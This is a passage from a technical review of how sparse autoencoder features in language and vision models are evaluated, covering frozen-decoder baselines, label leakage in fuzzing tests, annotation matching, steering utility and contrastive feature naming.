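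- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 73,728 features each. The researchers compared three scores besides reconstruction, including interpretability and probing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features per SAE and then judged whether each of 100 passages activated the feature. For probing, the researchers picked the feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, and trained a classifier on that feature alone.

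The *editing* test replaced some of the feature values for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from more than one baseline. The table for BatchTopK, one SAE design, shows that the probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the editing result from the soft-frozen one.

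| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines are competitive with the trained SAE, but none matches it in every column. The trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons tested. They did significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30, although these tests are rough, with only three training runs each.

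A small difference in accuracy can also mean a larger relative difference in errors. When the classifier could use the five best features instead of one, its accuracy was 0.85 with the trained SAE and 0.80 with the frozen decoder baseline, so it made about a third more errors with the baseline.

Some of the editing results are almost uninformative. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves all the other facts alone but never changes the intended one. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so matching them there is little evidence that a baseline works. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet still scored 0.485 for editing. The editing comparison is informative only on layer 12, where trained SAEs scored well above 0.5.

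### But the other half still learns

One objection is that these SAEs aren't random. In the frozen-decoder version, the encoder still has about 170 million adjustable weights. Interpretability and probing scores use only the features' activations, which the encoder computes, so the part being scored can still learn. It is still surprising that an encoder trained with random decoder directions learns patterns that a language model can describe, but the scores may accurately reflect those patterns.

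The frozen encoder is a better null for activation proxies because each feature's activity is a random projection of the network's activations with a learned cut-off. Interpretability scores did fall with this encoder, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That is still a large share for random vectors, though Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that random directions in BERT produce recognisable top sentences. The test was also lenient, since half of the passages were random ones on which the feature was inactive, and these seldom expose a description that is too broad.

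For scores that use the decoder direction, such as name similarity, the right null would be a decoder frozen at random directions. A random direction can be close to the right word only by luck, even if the feature's activations make sense. Korznikov and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

The soft-frozen decoder had the most impressive results, and its directions have more freedom than the name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction $r$ allows

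$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. The SAE can choose $u$ freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction is enormous by the standards of chance.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a given true direction lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below $10^{-315}$. This is a good argument against exact recovery, but it doesn't rule out partial recovery, because a direction that starts from the nearest point could still reach a cosine of roughly 0.67 with its target.

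Their own follow-up experiment supports this reply for editing. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With the same kind of random start and no movement allowed, it was 0.56. A small amount of movement therefore produced most of the improvement over the fully frozen version. Movement made no clear difference to the probing score (0.67 frozen, 0.64 with a limit of 0.95, 0.66 with a limit of 0.8), as expected, because that score ignores the decoder.

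The researchers counter with evidence from ordinary training. After only 5% of its training, one of their standard SAEs explained 80% of the variance, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86%. They suggest that SAEs get much of their performance by choosing well among nearly random directions. This is plausible for reconstruction, but they don't claim to have confirmed the mechanism.

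Dictionaries with no learned parts have usually done worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that learned features had higher simulation scores than several baselines, especially in early layers. The advantage remained when the test used only random passages, although all scores were lower. Paulo and colleagues built an SAE entirely from random directions and found that changing its features had no interpretable effect on the model's output, even in late layers.

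For CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues compared images that activate features of trained and untrained SAEs. Some trained features looked clearer in two of the four layers, while many in the other two were ambiguous. They didn't score these images, so the comparison is only an impression.

The frozen baselines show that good benchmark scores don't establish that an SAE's decoder directions are correct. An SAE whose directions can't be the true ones can still score fairly well on reconstruction, probing and editing. Whether a fully trained SAE's features are correct remains open, and the researchers describe their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside every new design and reporting the gap for each score separately.

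### Recovery when the answer is known

Researchers can use artificial data to check directly whether the directions an SAE learns are correct. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the known directions, and nearly all the directions they recovered were common ones. The most common directions were present in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Missing a direction that rare seems forgivable and barely increases reconstruction error.

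Rarity can't be the whole explanation. In an easier version, every direction was present in one sample in 160. The same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting any with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. The data evidently contained enough information to find the directions, and the other designs reconstructed the data another way.

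The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But on Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one, as they were for the other designs, so this success doesn't make TopK a safe choice for real models.

On SynthSAEBench, where the known features are correlated, TopK again did best. With 100 active features, the average cosine between a true direction and its nearest decoder direction was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance.

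How well SAEs recover known directions depends on how crowded the space is. Heap and colleagues used 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, or two per dimension, compared with 32 per dimension in the harder test. With about five directions present at a time and a suitable sparsity penalty, standard SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to a real language model, so the 7–9% recovery rate isn't an estimate for Gemma or Claude.

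### A test that can be passed without reading

Chen looked at how much of a test a simple rule can pass without using the description. This keeps the features the same, whereas using a random model or dictionary changes them.

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features, stores the results of fuzzing tests for an SAE on GPT-2 small. A typical test used 20 passages in which the feature was active and five in which it wasn't, each 17 tokens long with some tokens marked. The software centred each active passage on the strongest activation, so the most active token was nearly always the ninth, and it was marked. The software marked tokens in the inactive passages by a fixed random procedure that almost never chose the ninth.

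A rule can therefore answer "yes" whenever the centre token is marked and ignore everything else. Chen compared this rule with the stored answers for 500 random features. Because active passages outnumber inactive ones, he used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of active passages that get a "yes" and the share of inactive ones that get a "no". Always answering "yes" scores 0.5. The rule scored 0.979, and the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

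The number of marks also helps distinguish active passages from inactive ones. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. They differed because the software marked only the strongly active tokens in active passages, but counted every active token when deciding how many marks to place in inactive ones. A rule based on the number of marks alone scored 0.969.

### How much such a rule can score

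Chen gives a bound for any rule that uses only the marks. Let $q_+$ be the probability that the rule says "yes" to an active passage and $q_-$ the probability that it says "yes" to an inactive one. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big(q_+ + 1 - q_-\big) = \tfrac12\big(1 + q_+ - q_-\big).$$

The difference $q_+ - q_-$ can't exceed the *total variation distance* between the marks in active and inactive passages. For mark counts, this is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each count:

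$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac12\big(1 + \text{TV}\big), \qquad \text{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_s \lvert p_+(s) - p_-(s)\rvert.$$

Suppose active passages have one mark 50% of the time, two marks 40% and four marks 10%, while inactive passages have two marks 20% of the time and four marks 80%. The distance is ½(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.7, so no rule based on the count can score above 0.85. The rule "yes, unless there are four marks" scores exactly 0.85.

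If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, the distance is zero and every such rule scores exactly 0.5. One possible repair is therefore to copy the marks for each inactive passage from a random active one. Chen derived this repair but didn't build or test the resulting passages.

For simulation, the corresponding clue is which passage a token comes from. A rule that predicts one constant value for each passage can reach a correlation of at most $\eta$, where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in activations that lies between passages. In OpenAI's neuron data, $\eta$ averaged 0.288 over 400 neurons, while the correlation for GPT-4's published predictions averaged 0.160. A rule that predicts activity on the first five passages, which are always the strongest, gave a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, and Chen thought of the rule after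 looking at the data, so this result only shows how well such a rule can score on the benchmark.

### The clue moves when the software changes

Newer Neuronpedia tests for Gemma use 127-token passages in which the strongest activation can occur anywhere. On these passages, the centre rule scored only 0.552, but counting marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. This comparison covers only 12 features.

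The current version of *delphi*, the open software for detection and fuzzing, doesn't centre its passages by default. (Its centring option is inverted, so switching it on turns centring off.) However, *delphi* always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive passage, but rarely marks it in an active one. Answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked scored 0.978.

Chen also found that delphi uses the same random seed to choose the examples for writing a description and the examples for testing it. As a result, 10 of the 50 active test passages for each feature had already been shown to the model that wrote the description, so those passages weren't held out. SAEBench avoids the clues from marks because it uses detection, which doesn't have them.

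### Did the clues affect real scores?

There are good reasons not to dismiss the published scores on this basis. Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software and had to infer which version had been used. If the marks in inactive passages were placed uniformly at random, the centre rule would average 0.880, still above 0.838, but it would beat the language model in only about half of the tests. The counting rule's result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where those marks were.

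The language models also don't seem to have relied on the centre clue. If they had followed it consistently, they would have scored close to 0.98. In the first 50 features, each model saw 11 active passages whose centre token was unmarked and accepted 9 or 10 of them, at least as large a share as when the centre token was marked. Eleven passages are too few to be conclusive, and the models did tend to score higher on features where counting marks worked well. That could mean they used the count, or that some features are easier.

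Most people use these scores to compare features, so it matters whether the clues change how features rank. Chen tested this on 49 features with simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores of a rule that always predicts activity at the centre, and 0.73 with Jev's scores on ordinary text, where the centre clue was absent. By the criterion he had set in advance, the test didn't show that the clue reorders features.

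The result doesn't show that the order is safe either. In a check with artificial rankings, the same test detected a problem reliably only when the clue made up at least 70% of the mixture, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

A model trained on such passages could certainly learn the clues. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from Neuronpedia's passages and descriptions, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, which is 83% as high. On ordinary text, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

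### Shuffled descriptions on ordinary text

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text so that the strongest activation fell at a random position, and added random passages. Predicting activity at the centre then gave a correlation of 0.003, and predicting it at the best single position, chosen after the fact, gave only 0.015.

Jev then predicted the activity of the 49 features twice, once from their own descriptions and once from descriptions shuffled among the features. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, and the right description did better for 46 of the features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, averaged 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. These are simulation correlations and can't be compared with the balanced accuracies above.

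Most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within a passage, which it couldn't have done by knowing only that the passage was active. Jev's developer doesn't disclose its training data, but the data can't have included these activations, because Chen computed them for the study. The result is good evidence, at least for one SAE, that automated scores can depend on the description and aren't just an artifact of how researchers cut the passages. A score is harder to interpret without the score of the best rule that uses no description on the same passages, and Chen recommends always reporting both.

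Shuffling usually compares a feature's description with one about something else, so a description that is too broad can still score higher than the shuffled one. If a feature is active on plural nouns in recipes, for example, "plural nouns" will easily score higher than "legal citations". If the shuffle happens to replace the description with another feature's "plural nouns", the score stays the same.

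*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a harder comparison. For each feature, a researcher finds the other features that are most often active on the same text. A language model then judges whether the description fits the feature's own passages better than passages chosen to contrast it with those neighbours. The description "plural nouns" should score no better than chance when the comparison is with another feature for plural nouns.

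The paper also suggests a correction that needs less computation: dividing a description's detection score by the number of features that share the description. With 101 features called "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would become 0.009. This is probably too harsh, because if an SAE has learned several near-copies of one feature, the correction would penalise a correct description for duplication in the dictionary. The comparison with neighbours would also give near-copies a low score, but it would show which features the description doesn't distinguish.

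## Do proxy scores agree with human labels and interventions?

A score well above its null baselines reflects something meaningful, but it may still rank the wrong name first. Researchers can check this only when they know the right answer, so they test the proxy on concepts that people have labelled or on inputs that they have changed in a known way. If it does well there, they use it for features without labels.

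Trusting a proxy on unlabelled features because it worked on labelled ones assumes that the two groups are alike, and often they aren't. Annotators mark things that are easy to see and name, such as the shape of a bird's bill, so a proxy that works for bill shapes may do worse on a feature for overexposed photographs. It is safer to generalise from a proxy's failures than from its successes, because if a score can't distinguish good features from random ones on labelled data, there is little reason to trust it on unlabelled data.

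### Matching features to annotations

Klotz and colleagues used two labelled datasets, CUB (bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes) and COCO (everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object). They trained SAEs of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 features each, on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

They reduce each feature to a list of the images on which it is active, ignoring how strongly it activates. *One-to-one matching* then finds the feature with the highest F1 for each attribute. They define precision as the share of a feature's active images that have the attribute, and recall as the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng swap the two definitions, which doesn't change F1.

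An attribute gets a low score in one-to-one matching if the SAE has divided it among several features. Klotz and colleagues therefore also look for a *coalition*, a small group of features that counts as active when at least one member is. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds the coalition step by step:

1. Take all the images that have the attribute and pick the feature that matches them best.
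2. Set aside the images on which that feature is active, and pick the feature that best matches the rest.
3. Stop at three features, or earlier if the newest one doesn't raise the F1 of the whole coalition.

To pick features, the recommended version uses

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5,$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall in the paper's sense. This gives precision more weight, because a member that misses some images does little harm if another member covers them.

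Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped belly. Each of these 100 activates exactly one of two SAE features, A for thin stripes or B for broad bands. Feature C activates on stripes anywhere on the bird.

| Feature | Active on | With a striped belly | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (thin belly stripes) | 50 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B (broad belly bands) | 44 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| C (stripes anywhere) | 150 | 90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

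One-to-one matching picks C, with an F1 of 0.72. The algorithm starts with A, which misses 50 striped bellies. B is active on 40 of those and on four other photographs, so the algorithm adds it next, which gives an F1 of 0.93. Adding C would catch eight more striped bellies but also bring in 60 wrong photographs, lowering the F1 to 0.75, so the algorithm stops. If it had also used F1 to choose which feature to add, it would have started with C and ended with all three features and an F1 of 0.75.

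Klotz and colleagues introduce the method with a different kind of split, in which one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies. A coalition of the two can't capture the attribute "striped belly", which requires both features to be active at once, because it would also be active on every striped wing and every plain belly. The method therefore raises an SAE's score for dividing a concept into varieties but not for representing it as a combination of parts.

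Larger dictionaries offer more candidate features, and so more matches by chance. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, and coalitions still matched the annotations better than single features did. Choosing a coalition's members one after another also worked better than taking the best individual matches. With ten features per attribute, one COCO dictionary scored 0.34 with the first method and 0.08 with the second. On the birds, however, every SAE scored well below classifiers trained directly on the embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about the attributes that no small group of features isolates.

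### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, to tell a feature for striped bellies from one for the reeds where striped birds stand. For example, an image-editing model changed a solid breast to a spotted one and left the bird, its pose and the background the same. This gave 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. For the everyday scenes, they only removed objects, because added objects often look unnatural, and kept 2,534 pairs.

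Each edit of a bird adds one attribute and removes another. For each of the two, the researchers take the coalition that they matched to it earlier and see whether it switches on (+1), switches off (−1) or stays the same (0). Averaging over the pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and the result is the *targeted attribute perturbation alignment score*:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

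Suppose 100 edits turn a solid belly into a striped one. The coalition for "striped" switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. The coalition for "solid" switches off in 40 pairs and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30. The score is 0.85, where a perfect response would give 2. If both coalitions had really been tracking the background, nothing would have switched and the score would be 0. (For the scenes, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1.)

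The edited pictures are imperfect ground truth. Human checkers rejected 36% of the scenes that an automatic check had passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They then checked every scene in the final set. Among the bird pairs, they checked only those that the automatic check had flagged, and a later blind test suggested that about 10% of the unflagged pairs were faulty.

An edit can also disturb unrelated features. Coalitions for attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The rate for the birds seems rather high, but such changes can go in either direction, so they partly cancel out in a score that counts direction.

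### The monosemanticity score's sanity check

With these two measures, Klotz and colleagues tested whether older scores could distinguish a trained SAE from a meaningless one. They computed each score for their trained SAEs, for an untrained TopK SAE, and for random activations.

| Score | What it measures | Result without training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching F1 | agreement with annotations | clearly lower |
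| TAPAScore | response to a changed attribute | near zero |
| Monosemanticity score | similarity of the images that activate a feature | hardly different |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | how well features predict annotated attributes | hardly different on birds, lower on scenes |
| CKNNA | whether images that were close together stay close | higher for the untrained SAE |

The paper plots these scores without printing their values, but the pattern is clear. The monosemanticity score needs no labels, and Pach and colleagues had validated it against human judgments. Yet it barely separated trained SAEs from untrained ones on either collection, and it didn't separate trained SAEs from random activations. Heap and colleagues found much the same for automated interpretability scores on language models, where an average over many features also failed to reveal training.

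Averaging the score across features may cause much of the problem. Pach and colleagues designed the score for single features, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, and it agreed well with human judgments when two features differed widely. If training raised one feature in ten from 0.3 to 0.8 and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.05. The result is strong evidence against using the average to compare whole SAEs, but weaker evidence against using the score to find a few very coherent features.

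The matching score and TAPAScore passed, but this was not a hard test, because neither half of the untrained SAE had learned anything. Klotz and colleagues didn't test their scores against the partly frozen SAEs that did so well on other benchmarks, which could still learn in the half that wasn't frozen.

### Better matches, worse responses

The two label-based measures don't always agree. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings of the birds, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries evidently contained features that were active on the right photographs for the wrong reason and so didn't respond properly when only the attribute changed.

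The same pattern appeared on the scenes, but it was milder. Matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off, while TAPAScore declined in the larger dictionaries for three of the four designs. The fourth, Matryoshka, kept improving up to 2,048 features, though its scores were lower overall. Across all the SAEs trained on scenes, TAPAScore had almost no correlation with coalition matching and a negative correlation with one-to-one matching. On the birds, the correlation was positive.

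Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is reasonable advice for small image collections but may not hold for larger ones. On the bird photographs, the reconstructions of two designs got worse as their dictionaries grew. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, so the cause may have been too few photographs rather than too many features. The decline was also much weaker with DINOv2, where the Matryoshka SAEs for the birds responded best at the largest sizes.

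A match with human labels is only a correlation, and the coalition that best matches an attribute can fail when somebody changes that attribute. The feature that best matched "sports ball", for example, was most active on four pictures of tennis, at least one of which had no visible ball.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Editing a picture tests how a feature responds to its input, while steering tests how it affects the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two for language models in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on three open models, using five designs at six levels of sparsity.

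The interpretability score is the average accuracy on SAEBench's detection test over 1,000 features per SAE. The steering test used 100 of those features, adding a multiple of each one's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

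They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's $\tau_b$. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability score and steering performance ($\tau_b$) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token, although each of these groups contains only 15 SAEs.

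So the proxy gives some information about steering, but not enough to choose an SAE by. The three models' average steering scores were also very low, between 0.13 and 0.17, which makes it hard for one SAE to score clearly above the others. Steering utility is also partly a proxy, because a language model produced the ratings, but it does depend on what happens after the feature becomes active.

Wang and colleagues suspected that most features have little influence on the output whatever their descriptions say. To find the influential ones, they amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's *token confidence*, the negative average log-probability of its $k$ most likely next tokens. They kept features that changed it a lot in either direction. This roughly doubled the steering scores:

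| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| An earlier selection method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Largest change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Some of the improvement may come from hindsight, because the paper tested several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. It reports an average gain of 52.5% over the earlier method, but the averages in its table imply about 30%. Even so, selecting features by their effect on the output clearly improved steering more than choosing a more interpretable SAE would have.

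The reported $\tau_b$ of −0.069 compares an SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain in steering score from selecting influential features, not with its steering score afterwards. It therefore doesn't quite show, as the paper claims, that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes once those features have been selected. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable SAE's from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, yet the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. The interpretability scores also describe each SAE as a whole, so they don't show whether the selected features are themselves easy or hard to interpret.

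### Naming with contrasting images

The mistakes that edited pictures reveal are often already present in the naming step. If a neuron responds to cartons, and the probing images show cats sitting in cartons, a method that looks only at the images that activate the neuron most may name it "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of these images with the most similar image, by CLIP similarity, on which the neuron's activation is below its average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa.

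They use the contrasts twice. First, an image-text model sees both sets and proposes names for whatever appears only in the active set. Then CLIP chooses among the candidates, after a subtraction. Let $p$ be the embedding of an active picture and $q$ that of its contrast, both of length 1. The method computes

$$v = p - \gamma\,(p \cdot q)\,q,$$

adds up these vectors over the active pictures, weighted by activation, and picks the name whose text embedding has the largest inner product with the sum. With $\gamma = 1$, it removes everything in $p$ that points along $q$.

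In two dimensions, let "carton" be (1, 0) and "cat" be (0, 1). A picture of a cat in a carton lies at (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. The contrast, a cat without a carton, lies at (0, 1). Its inner product with the picture is 0.8, so subtracting 0.8 times the contrast from the picture leaves (0.6, 0). "Carton" then scores higher, 0.6 to 0.

The subtraction can also remove too much. One SAE feature responded to elephants, and its contrasts were other animals from the same surroundings. Subtracting them removed most of the feature's animal-like content, and the method named it "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the name became "African elephant". On photographs of skin lesions, the active and contrasting pictures had an average similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction at that similarity leaves a vector only $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$ times as long as the original and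 removes much of the useful signal.

Bouanani and colleagues judged the names in three ways. First, they had an image generator draw pictures of each name and measured the neuron's average activation on them as a share of its highest activation on the probing images. Second, they computed the AUROC for separating these generated pictures from 500 ordinary photographs by activation. Third, they correlated the neuron's activation on real photographs with SigLIP's estimate of how well the name fits each one. The table gives averages for four networks, with 200 units each, when all methods chose from the same fixed list of names. SemanticLens, the method they extended, uses no contrasts.

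| Naming method | Activation on generated pictures | Generated against ordinary pictures | Correlation with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| SemanticLens | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

All three measures are proxies. The generated pictures test the network itself on new inputs, but, as in *CoSy*, they can't show when a name is too narrow. Contrasting images tend to make names more specific, so the first two measures may favour the new method. The third uses pseudo-labels, and the paper calls it a proxy. Linear Explanations came first on that measure, as it did when Oikarinen and colleagues used human labels. This agreement is some evidence that SigLIP's labels are reliable, though both comparisons used a correlation, which suits a method that fits the whole range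 of activations.

Individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. For example, other methods named one SAE feature "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures generated from those names barely activated it. The contrastive method named it "spider web", and pictures generated from that name activated it strongly. One of the five photographs that most activate the feature also shows a web with no spider.

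### Testing descriptions on new images

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid et al., ICLR 2026 workshop) adapts the detection test from language models to images. GPT-4.1 receives only a feature's description and up to 200 held-out images, half of which activate the feature, and classifies each image by whether the description applies. The F1 score between these classifications and the feature's activity is called *semantic label quality*. Random answers score about 0.5.

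They used it to compare ways of writing descriptions for three kinds of image: computer-generated faces, tissue samples from cancer patients, and satellite pictures. Showing the describing model more examples helped for all three, but showing it only the most active ones did not. On the tissue samples, the most extreme examples gave an average score of 0.636, while examples from a wider range of activations gave up to 0.699. A feature for weak staining might be most active on empty slides, which are poor examples of weakly stained tissue.

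The choice of inactive examples had less predictable effects.

| Inactive examples | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.673 |
| Random images | 0.659 | 0.684 | 0.696 |
| Similar real images | 0.597 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Generated counterparts | 0.672 | 0.605 | 0.652 |

(Each cell gives the better of two ways to find similar images.) A generated counterpart shows the same scene without the concept. This works for a hat, which the generator can remove from a person's head, but it is unclear what a picture of open water should look like without the water.

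Using similar real images as inactive examples made the descriptions worse than using no inactive examples, although Bouanani and colleagues had found that similar images improve names. The two studies select the images differently, and Meissen and colleagues think that real pictures differing in only one respect are rare. The measures may also explain part of the disagreement. Semantic label quality uses ordinary inactive images, which seldom reveal that a description is too broad, so a more specific description gains little and loses points for every active image it misses. Tests with generated pictures penalise descriptions that are too broad. Neither paper alone supports a general conclusion about contrasts.

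Meissen and colleagues tested the score on 14 attributes of the faces whose names they already knew, such as glasses and beards. They trained a detector for each attribute and described it as if it were an unlabelled feature. The generated descriptions scored 0.852 with random inactive examples and 0.875 with generated counterparts, and the true names scored 0.882. They take this as evidence that the score is faithful. But one description for "red lipstick" was "dark/black lipstick", and one for "dark hair" was "visible natural hair (no head coverings)". If descriptions as wrong as these lower the average score by only 0.03, a small difference in the score is a poor guide to which description is right.

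The paper's appendix explains why. Let $\phi$ be the F1 with which a feature tracks its true concept, and let $c$ be the overlap between that concept and a wrong description: the probability that either applies when the other does. If the feature's errors have nothing to do with the description, the wrong description scores approximately

$$F_1 \approx c\,\phi.$$

Suppose a feature tracks sunglasses with an F1 of 0.95, and its description is "sunny weather". If $c$ is 0.8, the description scores 0.76, the same as it would for a feature that tracked sunny weather with an F1 of 0.76. The score is therefore a proxy too, and the paper that proposes it describes it as a measure of self-consistency, not correctness. Editing a picture to remove the sunglasses but keep the sun would distinguish the two cases.

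### Ground truth from imperfect maps

Some datasets fall between full annotation and none because their labels are known to be partly wrong. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies embeddings, vectors that each summarise a year of satellite images for a ten-metre square of land. There is no established way to have a language model describe such a square, but published maps record what is on the ground. The researchers collected 14 maps with classes such as water, cropland and tree cover. Some are several years older than the embeddings, some have cells 500 metres wide, and some contradict one another.

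To allow for this, they merged similar classes from different maps into 20 groups, so that the result doesn't depend on any single map. They also set a low threshold, counting a feature as aligned with a class if its AUROC was at least 0.65 in either direction, so a feature that is inactive on water also counts as aligned with water.

On one set of embeddings, a single coordinate of the original vector aligned with a median of 12 of the 20 groups. Of 672 features from a Matryoshka SAE, 88% aligned with at most one group, but most of these aligned with no group at all (80% of the total, against 8% that aligned with exactly one). An SAE with a frozen random decoder had a similar share of features aligned with at most one group, at 89%.

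The explanation is a matter of arithmetic. For a feature that is simply on or off,

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12\,(1 + a - b),$$

where $a$ is the share of the class's pixels on which the feature is active and $b$ is the share of other pixels. To reach 0.65, $a$ has to exceed $b$ by 0.30. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels, so most features can't reach the bar for any large class. A feature that was active only on vineyards, and on all of them, would have an AUROC of 0.525 for cropland if vineyards made up 5% of it.

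Benson and colleagues conclude that the count reflects sparsity rather than what the SAE has learned. The SAE's learned directions outperformed the random ones mainly in reconstruction, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained compared with 22%. The maps were still useful for comparing the two SAEs, because the same labels and threshold applied to both. Errors in the maps can make both scores wrong without hiding a large difference between them, so partial ground truth is better suited to comparing a feature set with its baseline than to validating an individual feature.

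Agreement with a map can also mislead, because nearby places tend to resemble one another and any compact region will therefore fit some map fairly well. The researchers picked out three features that are active on woody vegetation. For one, 80% of the most active patches lay in tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91% lay in cold northern climates. But when the researchers divided forest patches into random compact regions of the same size, those regions agreed with the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did.

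### Features that nobody annotated

A feature may be real and useful even though no annotation matches it. How much this objection matters depends on the direction of the comparison. Klotz and colleagues start from each attribute and look for matching features, so a camera blur feature that matches no attribute does not directly lower the SAE's score. Their score measures how well the SAE covers the annotated concepts. Benson and colleagues start from each feature and look for matching concepts, so the vineyard feature counts as unmatched.

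Even the first approach penalises an SAE that groups images differently from the annotators. The coalition for "orange upperparts" was most active on orange birds, but three of the top four had their orange underneath. A feature for orange birds is coherent, yet most of these pictures count as errors under the annotations. One of the top pictures for "striped breast" counted against the feature only because an annotator had mislabelled it.

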